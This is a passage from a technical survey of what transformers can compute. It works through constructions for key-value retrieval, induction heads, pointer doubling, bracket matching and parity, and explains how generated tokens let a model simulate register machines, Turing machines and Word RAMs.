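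The number of bits grows like $\log n$, so heads times width times bits grows like $n \log n$, as in the lower bound, but with a larger constant. For 1,000 entries, the construction needs a width of 2,002, while the minimum at 16 bits is about 208. Strobl and colleagues show only that the number of FFN parameters is polynomial in $n$.

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) describes the same strategy as possible but inefficient, and measures the inefficiency in a small experiment. On a recall task with 500 tokens, a trained one-layer transformer needed a width of 128, while a width of 16 was enough for a two-layer one. One layer of width 16 was also enough when a short convolution added information from the three preceding positions to each vector. The convolution can put the key and its value into the same position, a step that a single attention layer lacks.

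### Why one hard-attention head cannot do it

Packing depends on softmax giving different weights to different tokens. Strobl and colleagues prove that a single hard-attention head cannot solve the adjacent, shuffled format for four or more entries, regardless of its width or precision.

Suppose the last token is a query for key 0. The input begins with either 0 $x$ 1 $y$, where the answer is $x$, or 1 $x$ 0 $y$, where the answer is $y$. All later tokens stay the same. Let $x$ and $y$ each be 0, 1, 2 or 3.

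1. In inputs that begin with 0 $x$ 1 $y$, keep $y$ fixed and change $x$. The four inputs need four different answers but differ only at position 2. If the head ignored position 2 for two of them, it would produce the same output for both. It must therefore attend to position 2 for at least three values of $x$, so those three score at least as high there as $y$ does at position 4.
2. In inputs that begin with 1 $x$ 0 $y$, the same reasoning shows that for any $x$, at least three values of $y$ score at least as high at position 4 as $x$ does at position 2.
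3. Both conditions can hold only if at least three values of $x$ and at least three values of $y$ all tie for the highest score.

When positions 2 and 4 tie for the top score, leftmost attention picks position 2, so it cannot return $y$ when the input begins with 1 $x$ 0 $y$. Rightmost attention picks position 4, so it cannot return $x$ on 0 $x$ 1 $y$. For average-hard attention, at least two tokens $u$ and $w$ have the top score at both positions. The head then gives the same average for 0 $u$ 1 $w$ and 0 $w$ 1 $u$, because both sums contain the same token and position vectors, but the correct answers are $u$ and $w$ respectively.

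The proof covers only one head, although the theorem doesn't state this restriction. With $2n + 1$ hard-attention heads, one for each position, a full lookup table in the FFN would solve the task. The averaging case also requires that no FFN comes before the attention layer. An FFN there could write each token into a coordinate reserved for its position, and a head that averages all positions would then collect the entire input.

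### Two layers of width 7

With a second attention layer, the adjacent, shuffled format needs only one head per layer, a width of 7 and a number of bits that grows like $\log n$. The first layer copies each key to the position of its value, and the second performs the lookup for shuffled pairs. The seven coordinates form three slots and a flag:

| Coordinates | Content |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | the token at this position |
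| 3–4 | empty at first, then the key fetched by the first layer |
| 5–6 | the number of the pair, from the position embedding |
| 7 | 0 if the position holds a value, −1 otherwise |

Each number is represented as one of $n + 1$ points on a circle. In the first layer, the attention queries and keys are both computed from the pair number. A key and its value in the input have the same pair number, so their positions tie for the highest score. Leftmost attention selects the key, and the head copies it into coordinates 3 and 4. The residual connection preserves everything else.

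In the second layer, the keys consist of the fetched key and the flag, and the queries consist of the token and the negated flag. Using the blocks from the table, the matrices are

$$W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & I & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The query at the last position is $(c_2, 1)$ in the example. The flag lowers the score of every position that does not hold a value by 1:

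| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Fetched key | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Score | −1.81 | −0.81 | 0 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.31 | −0.69 | 0.31 | 0 |

The head selects position 4 and copies the value 3. Without the flag, the key at position 3 and the query's own position would also score 1, and leftmost attention would return the key instead of the value.

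*Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2025) gives another two-layer construction for key-value pairs, whose width grows like $\log N$ for $N$ pairs. Induction heads use the same two steps on ordinary text.

### What small transformers learned

Strobl and colleagues also trained transformers on all five formats. The models had one attention head per layer, learned embeddings, residual connections and no layer normalization. Each table was a random permutation, so every value occurred exactly once. The researchers ran each setting with five random seeds, for up to 10,000 batches of 256 examples per run.

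With 100 entries and one layer, the best of the five runs reached the following accuracies. Guessing would give 1%.

| Format | 2 coordinates per token | 4 | 8 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values only | 2.1% | 18.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Pairs in order | 15.8% | 93.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Shuffled pairs | 8.2% | 66.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Adjacent, in order | 2.4% | 19.3% | 99.9% | 100% |

For pairs, 2 coordinates per token are enough in theory, since the key and the value each take up one point on the circle, but training needed about 8. In the other two formats, the construction has a total width of 4, and training again needed about 8. Without position embeddings, the values-only format and the adjacent format in order stayed at 1%, as the theory predicts.

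Even with enough width, success depended on the random seed. For shuffled pairs with eight coordinates per token, the best run was perfect, but average accuracy was only 24.8%. The researchers describe the results as fairly bimodal, with some runs perfect and others near chance.

The adjacent, shuffled format was much harder, so its tables had only 2 to 20 entries. The best runs for three of the sizes were:

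| Entries | Layers | Width 16 | Width 32 | Width 100 | Width 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 23.5% |
| 5 | 2 | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 10 | 1 | 71.3% | 99.8% | 88.4% | 11.3% |
| 10 | 2 | 99.7% | 100% | 100% | 25.0% |
| 20 | 1 | 26.5% | 69.8% | 5.1% | 5.2% |
| 20 | 2 | 99.9% | 100% | 5.3% | 10.1% |

At 20 entries and width 32, one layer reached 69.8% in its best run and 38.8% on average, compared with 100% and 99.9% for two layers. A run could have included every possible input with five entries, but not with ten, because there are about $1.3 \times 10^{14}$ possible ten-entry inputs and a run used at most 2.56 million.

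The second layer clearly helped, but the lower bound does not explain why one layer did so badly. For 20 entries, the bound requires the product of heads, width and bits to be at least 29, and a single head of width 16 with 32-bit numbers already gives 512. The packing construction would need a width of 42 and, as the researchers note, a much larger FFN than these models had.

At width 200, one layer did no better than chance even on tables with two entries. The failures at large width must come from training, because a wide model can compute whatever a narrow one can by leaving the extra coordinates at zero. The researchers used a learning rate of 0.001 for every width. This may have been too high for the widest models, but they did not test that.

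Trained two-layer models can learn much the same mechanism as the hand-built one. In *Latest Exact Match Attention*, Brösamle (2026) trained models of width 64 on lists in which each key comes directly before its value. Their heads use queries and keys of −1s and 1s, and attend only to the most recent position whose key equals the query exactly. The first layer learned to copy each key to the position of its value, and the second learned to match it. After training on lists of eight pairs, the models were almost perfect on lists of 4,096. Softmax transformers learned the same two steps but also put some weight on other tokens. They found no solution when trained on long lists from the start, and had to begin with short lists and work up to longer ones.

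## Chaining retrievals through several layers

A head in the first layer can search only by a position's own token and its place in the input. A head in the second layer can also search by whatever the first layer copied to that position. The two-layer lookup above depends on this, because the first head copies each key to the position of its value before the second head searches for that key. On ordinary text, the same two steps form an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it.

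### The induction head

At position 10 of A C A B D A C D C A, the right answer is the C at position 7, because an A comes just before it. But the vector at position 7 contains only its own token and position. The first layer therefore uses a previous-token head to write each token's predecessor into an empty slot. (Position 1 has no predecessor, so its slot stays at zero.)

Each vector then has three slots, which hold the token, its predecessor and zeros. The second layer compares the current token with the stored predecessors:

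$$W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & I & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

A position scores 1 if its predecessor equals the current token, and 0 otherwise. At position 10, the positions that score 1 are 2, 4 and 7. Rightmost unique-hard attention selects position 7, and $W_O$ writes the C into the third slot. The same weights give the correct output everywhere:

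| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | C | A | B | D | A | C | D | C | A |
| Stored predecessor | – | A | C | A | B | D | A | C | D | C |
| Selected position | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Output | A | C | C | B | D | B | A | A | D | C |

(*The Transformer Cookbook* prints the query and the key the other way round, and lists eleven outputs for the ten positions.)

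Positions 1, 2, 4 and 5 have no match, so all their scores are 0 and every visible position ties. The head selects the rightmost one, which is the current position, and so copies the current token, as the task requires, without additional weights.

Average-hard and softmax attention need the recency term $-1/j$ from the section on addresses. At position 10, this term lowers the scores of the three matches to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.86 and makes all other scores negative. At position 5, where nothing matches, the current position still scores highest, at −0.2. Softmax also needs the large multiplier to select the most recent match.

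### Frequent successors and longer matches

Yang and colleagues also describe a variant that outputs whichever token has most often followed the current one. On the running example it gives A C C B D B A A A C. Only position 9 changes. There, C has been followed once by A and once by D, and the rule breaks the tie alphabetically.

The recipe computes how often each ordered pair of symbols has occurred, as a fraction of the visible positions, and an FFN compares the fractions. If a token has not occurred before, the fractions for its pairs are all zero, so every comparison holds and the printed rule wrongly returns A, the first letter of the alphabet, instead of the current token. The FFN has to check for this case separately.

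A shorter way to get the frequencies is to use average-hard attention in the second layer of the induction head. Position 10 then averages the tokens at positions 2, 4 and 7, which gives 2/3 for C and 1/3 for B. *Transformers on Markov data* (Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues, 2024) proves that two layers with one head each and no FFN can compute these frequencies. The required width is $3S + 2$ for $S$ symbols, or 14 for four symbols.

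Matching more than one token can change the prediction. The example ends with C A. The only earlier C A is at positions 2 and 3, and a B follows it, so a head that matches two tokens predicts B instead of C. To match the last $k$ tokens, every position must first collect the $k$ tokens before it. Two layers are enough if the first layer has $k$ heads, each fetching from a different distance.

With one head per layer, the collecting can proceed by doubling. The first layer combines each position with the one before it, so each vector covers two tokens. The second layer combines vectors that are two places apart, so each covers four. After $\lceil \log_2(k+1) \rceil$ such layers, every position has its own token and the $k$ before it, and one more layer does the matching. (The paper gives $\lceil \log_2(k+1) \rceil$ as the total. That would be a single layer for $k = 1$, where its own construction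 uses two, so the formula seems to leave out the matching layer.)

Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues also show that three layers are enough for any $k$ if the model has FFNs and layer normalization. The first two layers compress the preceding tokens into a vector, and normalization gives all these vectors the same length, so an exact match has the highest dot product in the third layer. This saves layers, but the vector must distinguish $S^k$ possible histories, so its width or precision must grow with $k$. They also trained one-head models on sequences in which each symbol depends on the previous $k$. Two-layer models learned this for $k = 4$, and three-layer models for $k = 8$, the largest value they tried.

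### Following a chain of links

The position an induction head finds can also be the starting point for another search. In the running example, position 10 leads to position 7, which holds a C. The most recent earlier C leads to position 3, which holds an A. That A leads to position 2, which holds another C, and the chain ends there because no C comes earlier.

With one layer per link, following $k$ links would take $k + 1$ layers, including the layer that stores the predecessors. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, show that a number of layers proportional to $\log k$ is enough, using a method called pointer doubling.

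In the second layer, every position copies the address of the position it finds, along with the token. In the third layer, every position uses this pointer as a query and copies the pointer stored at its target, which leads two links along the chain. Repeating the step gives four links, then eight. Chains that have ended point to a start token at position 0, which points to itself:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
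|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 2 (one link) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| After layer 3 (two links) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| After layer 4 (four links) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Doubling works because all positions follow their links at the same time. When position 10 looks up where position 7 leads, position 7 already holds the result.

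If $k$ is not a power of two, each position keeps a second pointer, which starts at one link. The binary digits of $k - 1$ determine which layers extend it. For $k = 3$, $k - 1$ is 10 in binary, so layer 3 leaves the second pointer alone and layer 4 extends it by two links. In layer 4, position 10 goes to position 3, two links away, and copies the one-link pointer stored there. This leads to position 2 and its C. The total number of layers is

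$$\lceil \log_2 k \rceil + 2$$

or 12 layers for 1,000 links. Sanford and colleagues round the logarithm down instead of up, which makes no difference for powers of two. For other values, one step of their proof adds only half the links it should, so their three-layer transformer for $k = 3$ would follow two links.

The vectors have constant width, and the numbers need on the order of $\log N$ bits for inputs of $N$ tokens, because the pointers are points on a circle. The proof allows queries, keys and values to be arbitrary functions of the vector at a position. Its count therefore includes attention layers but not the neurons that compute these functions.

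### Whether fewer layers would do

The evidence that depth must grow like $\log k$ depends on an unproven conjecture about parallel computing. The conjecture concerns machines that exchange messages in rounds, each with too little memory for the whole input. It holds that they need on the order of $\log N$ rounds to distinguish one cycle of $N$ nodes from two cycles of $N/2$ nodes. Sanford and colleagues show that such machines can simulate a transformer with $L$ layers in a number of rounds proportional to $L$. They also encode the cycles as a string in which following $k$ links shows whether there is one cycle or two. A transformer that could follow those links with far fewer than $\log k$ layers would therefore contradict the conjecture. This argument applies when $k$ grows like a power of $N$, up to $\sqrt{N}$, and the width times the number of heads stays well below $k$.

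For a single layer, Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye prove an unconditional limit by extending their bound on parity to this task. A layer of $k$ heads followed by a linear readout cannot follow $k + 1$ links, however wide the heads are.

Recurrent networks, which read the input one token at a time and keep a state of fixed size, can't use pointer doubling in the same way. According to Sanford and colleagues, they need at least $k$ layers or a width on the order of $N/k^6$. The width requirement is demanding only for short chains, since $N/k^6$ falls to 1 with a million tokens ($N$) and ten links ($k$).

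Sanford and colleagues also trained transformers with 2 to 6 layers to follow up to 16 links in strings of 100 tokens from a four-letter alphabet. Two-layer models learned to follow one link but had error rates of at least 10% on longer chains. Three layers were enough for two links, four layers for four links, five layers for eight and six layers for sixteen. These results fit the formula with the logarithm rounded up. In a six-layer model, the researchers found a first-layer head that attends to the previous token, a second-layer head that follows one link almost exactly, and later heads that follow several links.

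The experiment is a weaker test of the theory than it seems from these numbers. The width was 128, more than the 100 tokens in the input, so a model could also have collected much of the input in one vector and computed the answer in the FFN. Doubling the width helped about as much as adding a layer.

### Matching brackets in rounds

Each layer can also change what the next one searches for. Yang and colleagues use this to check whether brackets are balanced and nested at most two deep. Their recipe marks adjacent pairs such as `()` as matched, then repeats the search while ignoring the marked brackets.

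Each position $j$ has an active bit $a_j$, which is 1 until the bracket has found its partner. Two hard-attention heads fetch the nearest active brackets. One has a strict future mask, so it covers only the positions to the left, and the other has a strict past mask and covers only those to the right. For inputs of length $n$, the scores are

$$s_j^{\text{left}} = a_j - 1 + \frac{j}{n}, \qquad s_j^{\text{right}} = a_j - 1 - \frac{j}{n}$$

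An active bracket always scores higher than a matched one, and among active brackets the nearest scores highest. (The *Cookbook* prints $j/n - (a_j - 1)$, which adds 1 to the score of every matched bracket and so makes the head select those instead.)

Let $o_i$ be 1 for an opening bracket and −1 for a closing one, and let $l_i$ and $r_i$ be the same codes for the brackets fetched from the left and right, or 0 if there are none. Two neurons then update the active bit:

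$$a_i' = a_i - \mathrm{ReLU}(o_i - r_i + a_i - 2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(l_i - o_i + a_i - 2)$$

The first ReLU equals 1 only for an active opening bracket with a closing bracket to its right. The second equals 1 only for an active closing bracket with an opening bracket to its left. Other neurons clear $l_i$ and $r_i$ for the next round.

The string `(())(()())` needs two rounds:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
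|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | `(` | `(` | `)` | `)` | `(` | `(` | `)` | `(` | `)` | `)` |
| Active after round 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Active after round 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In round 2, the left-hand head at position 10 scores the active positions 1, 4 and 5 at 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, and the matched positions between −0.8 and −0.1. The head selects position 5, an opening bracket, and the FFN marks position 10 as matched. At the same time, the right-hand head at position 5 selects position 10.

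If no active bracket remains on one side, the head fetches a matched one, but this can't create a false pair. Matched brackets come in complete pairs, so the nearest matched bracket to the left of an active one is always a closing bracket, and the nearest to the right is always an opening bracket.

After the last round, one more head can check whether any active bit is still 1. A string such as `((()))` fails this check because its outer pair is still active after two rounds. Nesting up to depth $D$ takes $D$ rounds, and handling several types of brackets requires changing only the FFN. The averaging recipe in the section on copying handles any depth with two layers, but only for one type of bracket. The past mask limits where this construction applies, because models that generate text use only causal masks.

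### Star-free languages

Each of these constructions solves its task at every input length, but a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot solve some other simple tasks. Which tasks it can solve depends on the kind of attention, the position information and the numerical precision.

The most restricted case is unique-hard attention with masking and no position embedding. As Yang, Chiang and colleagues recount, earlier work proved that these transformers recognise exactly the star-free languages. A language here is a set of strings, and a transformer recognises it by answering yes for exactly those strings. A language is star-free if one can build it from finite sets of strings with three operations:

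- union, which combines two sets
- concatenation, which joins each string of one set to each string of another
- complement, which takes all strings that are not in a set

A star-free description cannot use the star, an operation that repeats a pattern any number of times. "Contains AB" is star-free because it is the concatenation of any string, AB and any string, and "any string" is the complement of the empty set. Some repeated patterns can also be described without the star. For example, the empty string and the strings AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on are exactly the strings that do not start with B, do not end with A, and contain neither AA nor BB.

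Equivalently, a language that a finite-state machine can recognise is star-free if there is a number $m$ such that repeating any block $m + 1$ times instead of $m$ times, in any surroundings, never changes whether the string belongs to the language. Brackets nested at most two deep satisfy this. For example, three opening brackets in a row already exceed the limit, so a fourth makes no difference. PARITY does not, because adding one more 1 always changes the answer.

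### Why parity is hard

Position embeddings do not enable transformers with unique-hard attention to compute parity. Kozachinskiy and colleagues cite earlier work showing that these transformers can solve only problems in AC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates polynomial in the input length. Johan Håstad proved that such a circuit with $d$ layers needs a number of gates exponential in $n^{1/(d-1)}$ to compute the parity of $n$ bits, so parity is outside AC⁰.

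The difficulty is that the output depends on every bit in every input. An AND gate with many inputs outputs 0 if any of them is 0, whatever the others are, and a unique-hard head similarly uses only the position it selects. Averaging heads respond to every bit, but by Hahn's lemma the effect of one bit shrinks like $1/n$ under softmax with bounded embeddings.

In a single softmax layer, even averaging is not enough to compute parity, because too few single-bit flips change the output. Kozachinskiy and colleagues prove this by showing that the layer's output depends on a fixed number of polynomial inequalities in the bits, with degrees that do not grow with $n$. A theorem by Kane limits how many flips can affect such an inequality on average. *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity* (2026) shows that the trade-off between the number of heads and the degree of a polynomial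 readout also applies when the readout is a ratio of two polynomials.

### Computing parity with softmax

A transformer can compute parity, which is whether the input contains an odd or even number of 1s, by chaining layers. One layer counts the 1s, and a later layer attends to the position whose number equals that count and retrieves whether that position is odd or even.

For the string 10110, the first layer computes the average 3/5. With keys $(2j, -j^2)$ and the query $(3/5, 1/5)$, the score at position $j$ is $(6j - j^2)/5$, which is highest at position 3. If every position has the value $(-1)^j$, the head retrieves −1, so the number of 1s is odd. (A start token at position 0 handles strings without 1s.)

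Hard attention can use these scores directly, but the gap of $1/n$ between them is too small for softmax. Multiplying the query by $n$ would fix this, but the weights can't include $n$ because they have to work at every length. The last position can get $n$ from its own position embedding, but it would then have to multiply $n$ by a computed average, which no fixed ReLU network can do exactly.

The four-layer construction by Kozachinskiy and colleagues uses attention to do the multiplication:

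1. The first FFN splits the input into an even number $M$ of strings by copying every $M$-th bit into each and setting the rest to 0. It also adds a single 1 to each string, so each contains at least one 1 but only a small fraction of all $n$ positions are 1s. Because $M$ is even, the added 1s do not change the total parity.
2. For each string, a head in the second layer computes a number $g$ between 5 and 10 that depends on the number of 1s.
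3. A head in the third layer gives position $i$ the score $g \ln i$, so its attention weight is proportional to $i^g$. The head averages the values $i^{10}$ from the position embedding, which gives approximately

$$n^{10}\,\frac{g+1}{g+11}$$

4. The fourth layer uses this number to build scores that are highest at the position equal to the number of 1s. The lead over all other positions is of the order of $n^6$, so softmax retrieves almost exactly 1 or −1. The last FFN combines the $M$ results.

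The third step is the multiplication, since its result is a function of the count times $n^{10}$. This network keeps the same margin at every length, while the margin of Chiang and Cholak's two-layer network shrinks like $1/n^2$.

The position embedding must contain very large numbers. At position 10,000, $i^{10}$ is $10^{40}$, while the largest 32-bit floating-point number is about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, so a low-precision model could not store this embedding directly. The researchers describe polynomial growth as practical for realistic input lengths, and it is a clear improvement on the unbounded growth in the earlier three-layer version.

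### Which architectural choices change the class

Precision matters more than the kind of attention. Svete and colleagues study transformers that receive the input followed by blank tokens. The number of blanks may grow as any fixed power of the input length $N$. They provide room for parallel computation, which makes exact comparisons with circuits possible. The weights may differ for each input length, as long as an algorithm with very little memory can produce them.

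With a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per coordinate, these padded transformers solve exactly the problems in AC⁰. If the number of layers stays fixed but the number of bits grows like $\log N$, they solve exactly those in TC⁰, which also allows gates that test whether at least a given number of their inputs are 1. Such gates can count, so the transformers can then compute parity, which they can't do with a fixed number of bits.

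Softmax and average-hard attention give the same classes here. Adding width makes no difference once width times bits of precision reaches the order of $\log N$, and precision beyond $\log N$ bits does not help either.

Depth changes which problems a transformer can solve. A transformer that repeats a block of layers about $\log N$ times can solve the same problems as circuits with about $\log N$ layers. Pointer doubling fits this pattern because each step after the second layer is the same and $\log_2 N$ repetitions are enough to follow $N$ links.

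| Transformer with a fixed number of layers | What it recognises | Parity |
|---|---|---|
| Unique-hard attention, masking, no position embedding | exactly the star-free languages | no |
| Unique-hard attention with position embeddings | only languages in AC⁰ | no |
| Softmax or average-hard attention, padding, fixed precision | exactly AC⁰ | no |
| Softmax or average-hard attention, padding, order $\log N$ bits | exactly TC⁰ | yes |

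Without position embeddings or padding, the way software rounds sums can affect what a head computes. Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud (2026), in *A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers*, study heads that add up their numerators and denominators from left to right at fixed precision. Once a denominator is large, rounding can leave it unchanged when a small term is added, while the numerator still changes. For example, a head can use this to remember the most recent of several symbols.

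These transformers recognise only star-free languages, and they can recognise every star-free language if the components between attention steps can be arbitrary functions. If heads instead ignore every token whose contribution is too small to change the denominator, the transformers recognise a smaller class of languages. Each head can then add items to its memory but never remove them.

The proof also directly shows why parity is impossible here. Suppose the same block of tokens repeats many times. The denominator can only grow and has finitely many possible values, so it eventually stops changing. After that, each repetition applies an order-preserving function to the numerator, which also has finitely many possible values, so the numerator eventually stops changing too. From then on, the head cannot distinguish $m$ repetitions from $m + 1$, and Nowak and colleagues show that adding heads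 or layers does not change this.

A recurrent layer can do computations that attention can't do at fixed precision. In *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders*, Steifer (2026) combines attention with DeltaNet, a recurrent mechanism that updates a fixed-size state at each token. The open model Qwen3-Next mixes layers of both types. In Steifer's task, the input is a string of bits followed by the address of one of them, and the model must output the XOR of that bit with the parity of the whole string.

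One DeltaNet layer can track the parity, and two attention layers can retrieve the address and then the bit. The width grows only like $\log N$. A model with only DeltaNet layers needs a state of at least $n - 1$ bits for a string of $n$ bits, because it reads the string before the input determines which bit it will need. A fixed-depth model with only attention layers and the same logarithmic width must first generate intermediate tokens to solve the task, and their number must grow at least as fast as some power of the input length.

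## Repeating retrieval over generated tokens to run a program

A transformer with a fixed number of layers can chain only a fixed number of retrievals before it produces a token. But each token it produces becomes new input, and the next pass starts again at the first layer. Over 1,000 tokens, a ten-layer model can therefore carry out a chain of computation up to 10,000 layers long. The intermediate tokens a model generates before its answer are called a chain of thought.

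Repeated retrieval makes parity easy to compute. Given the bits 10110, the model writes the parity of the bits so far, one token per bit: 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. For each token, one head fetches the next bit, and an FFN computes the XOR of that bit and the last token written. The final 1 means the input has an odd number of 1s.

A head in layer 3 can read only what layer 2 computed at earlier positions, so the lower layers cannot use a result from the top layer until the model has written it out as a token.

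Most programs also need memory that they can change, but a transformer cannot edit tokens already in its context. Constructions therefore have the transformer append a record of every write. To read a memory cell, an attention head retrieves the latest record with that cell's address.

### A register machine, step by step

Consider a machine with two registers, R1 and R2, which hold numbers from 0 to 7. A program of two lines adds R1 to R2:

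- Line 1: If R1 is 0, stop. Otherwise subtract 1 from R1 and go to line 2.
- Line 2: Add 1 to R2 and go to line 1.

Each token records one register write and the line to run next. The word embedding puts the register, its new value and the next line into separate one-hot slots. The next line determines which register the machine has to read, so the embedding can also supply the query. A single layer is then enough, with an attention head that fetches the latest value of that register and an FFN that converts the line and the value into the next token.

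Suppose the input sets R1 to 2 at position 1 and R2 to 3 at position 2. The model then generates the following run:

| Position | Token at this position | Query | Latest match | Value read | FFN's output (the next token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | R2 = 3, then line 1 | R1 | position 1 | 2 | R1 = 1, then line 2 |
| 3 | R1 = 1, then line 2 | R2 | position 2 | 3 | R2 = 4, then line 1 |
| 4 | R2 = 4, then line 1 | R1 | position 3 | 1 | R1 = 0, then line 2 |
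| 5 | R1 = 0, then line 2 | R2 | position 4 | 4 | R2 = 5, then line 1 |
| 6 | R2 = 5, then line 1 | R1 | position 5 | 0 | stop |

The latest record for R2 holds the answer, 5.

The FFN is a lookup table with 16 neurons, one for each combination of two lines and eight values. At position 4, only the neuron for line 1 and value 1 is active, and its output weights give the highest score to the token "R1 = 0, then line 2". The neuron for line 1 and value 0 selects "stop". A longer program needs more neurons but no more layers, as long as each line reads only one register.

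### Finding the latest write

At position 6, three records match the query for R1, and only the last of them is still valid. The recency term $-1/j$ from the section on addresses breaks the tie. If a matching register adds 1 to the score, the scores are:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record | R1 = 2 | R2 = 3 | R1 = 1 | R2 = 4 | R1 = 0 | R2 = 5 |
| Score | 0 | −0.5 | 0.67 | −0.25 | 0.8 | −0.17 |

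Position 5 has the highest score, but it is only 0.13 above position 3's, and such gaps shrink like $1/j^2$ as the record grows. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the scores of two consecutive writes to the same register can round to the same value from about position 4,096 on.

Large memories make this worse, because one-hot addresses become too wide and shorter codes have smaller gaps. For layer-norm hashes of length 1 and addresses up to $T$, Li and colleagues guarantee a gap of at least

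$$\frac{1}{4(T^2+1)^2}$$

The recency term has to be scaled down to fit within this gap, so near position $T$ the guaranteed difference between two consecutive writes to the same address is only about $1/(4T^6)$. Distinguishing them takes about 62 bits for $T = 1{,}000$, which already exceeds the 53 significant bits of a 64-bit floating-point number, and about 122 bits for $T = 1{,}000{,}000$. Theorists call this logarithmic precision because the number of bits grows only like $\log T$.

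Brösamle and Eckstein avoid small gaps by using more layers. Their model finds the latest match by binary search, with one layer for each binary digit of its position. In the example, the matches for R1 are at positions 001, 011 and 101. One of these positions starts with 1, so the first digit is 1. None starts with 11, so the second digit is 0. One match is at 101, so the last digit is 1 and the search ends at position 5. Query-key dot products are always whole numbers, so the gap is at least 1 before the usual scaling. The search takes 20 layers for a record of a million tokens.

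### Turing machines and loops

The first proofs of this kind worked by simulating Turing machines. A Turing machine has a tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and an internal state. At each step, the machine looks up its current state and the symbol it has just read in a table, which gives the new state, the symbol to write and the direction to move the head. A computing system is Turing complete if it can simulate every such machine, and so run any algorithm.

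In the 2021 construction by Pérez and colleagues, each generated token records one step of the Turing machine: the new state, the symbol written and the head's move. The construction uses hard attention and an encoder–decoder transformer, in which one stack of layers reads the input and another generates the output.

The tokens don't include the position of the cell the machine wrote to, so the model has to compute it by adding up the moves. Merrill and Sabharwal's 2023 version does this with an attention head that averages the moves. After the moves right, right, left and right, the machine's head is two cells from its start. The average move is 0.5, and normalizing this together with 1/4 gives the layer-norm hash of 2. Another attention head can use the hash as an address to fetch the latest symbol written to that cell. An FFN applies the machine's transition table, so each machine step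 takes one token. The model is decoder-only, like most current language models, but it requires a strict causal mask and an extra projection before layer normalization.

Between these two results, in 2023, *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* by Giannou, Rajput and colleagues achieved unlimited depth differently, by running a fixed stack of layers in a loop and feeding the whole output sequence back as the next input. The sequence holds both the program's instructions and its memory, and each pass can rewrite it. A constant number of layers is enough to implement program counters, function calls and conditional branches.

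Their machine can run on a single instruction, SUBLEQ, which subtracts one memory cell from another and jumps to a given line if the result is not positive. A loop can overwrite a memory cell, so it doesn't have to search for its latest value, but the sequence needs room for the entire memory from the start. A later project, *Loom*, adds more instructions and compiles C programs for such a machine. Standard language models generate tokens but don't loop in this way.

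### Random access at a reasonable price

A Turing machine is slow because its head has to travel to each cell. Sorting $n$ items takes about $n \log n$ steps on an ordinary computer, but simulating those steps on a Turing machine can take $n^2 \log n$. For 1,000 items, that is 10,000 steps compared with 10 million, ignoring constant factors. A transformer that writes one token per Turing machine step has the same disadvantage.

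Li and colleagues therefore simulate a Word RAM, an idealised computer that can access any memory cell in one step. Its cells hold words of $w$ bits, where $w$ grows like the logarithm of the input length plus the running time. Their model spells out each write in binary. With 4-bit words, storing 5 at address 3 produces the 11 tokens

`mem # 0011 # 0101`

Registers and the program counter, which holds the number of the current line, are also memory cells. A step that makes $K$ writes and ends with the marker `&` takes

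$$K(2w + 3) + 1$$

tokens. With 20-bit words and two writes, one for the result and one for the program counter, that is 87 tokens.

The layers carry out a step in four stages:

1. Two attention layers read the program counter. One finds the latest record with address 0, and the other fetches the value, which is a known distance away.
2. More heads read the operands. Every line of the program has its own heads, which all work at once, and an FFN keeps only the results for the current line. Another round of reads follows pointers, which are addresses that are themselves stored in memory.
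3. An FFN computes the result and the next program counter.
4. The model writes both out, one token at a time.

In the last stage, once the model has begun to write a new record, a search for the latest record may find the unfinished one. The model therefore uses only the result it computed at the last `&`, when all records were complete. At every other position, a head fetches that result and an FFN uses it to pick the next token.

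Addition, comparison and bitwise operations take one such step. Multiplication and division take about $w$ such steps, because the model carries them out digit by digit, as in long multiplication. A program of $t$ steps therefore generates on the order of $tw$ tokens if it doesn't multiply or divide, and $tw^2$ if it does. Any method that writes out its results needs at least about $w$ tokens per word, so $tw$ is optimal up to a constant factor.

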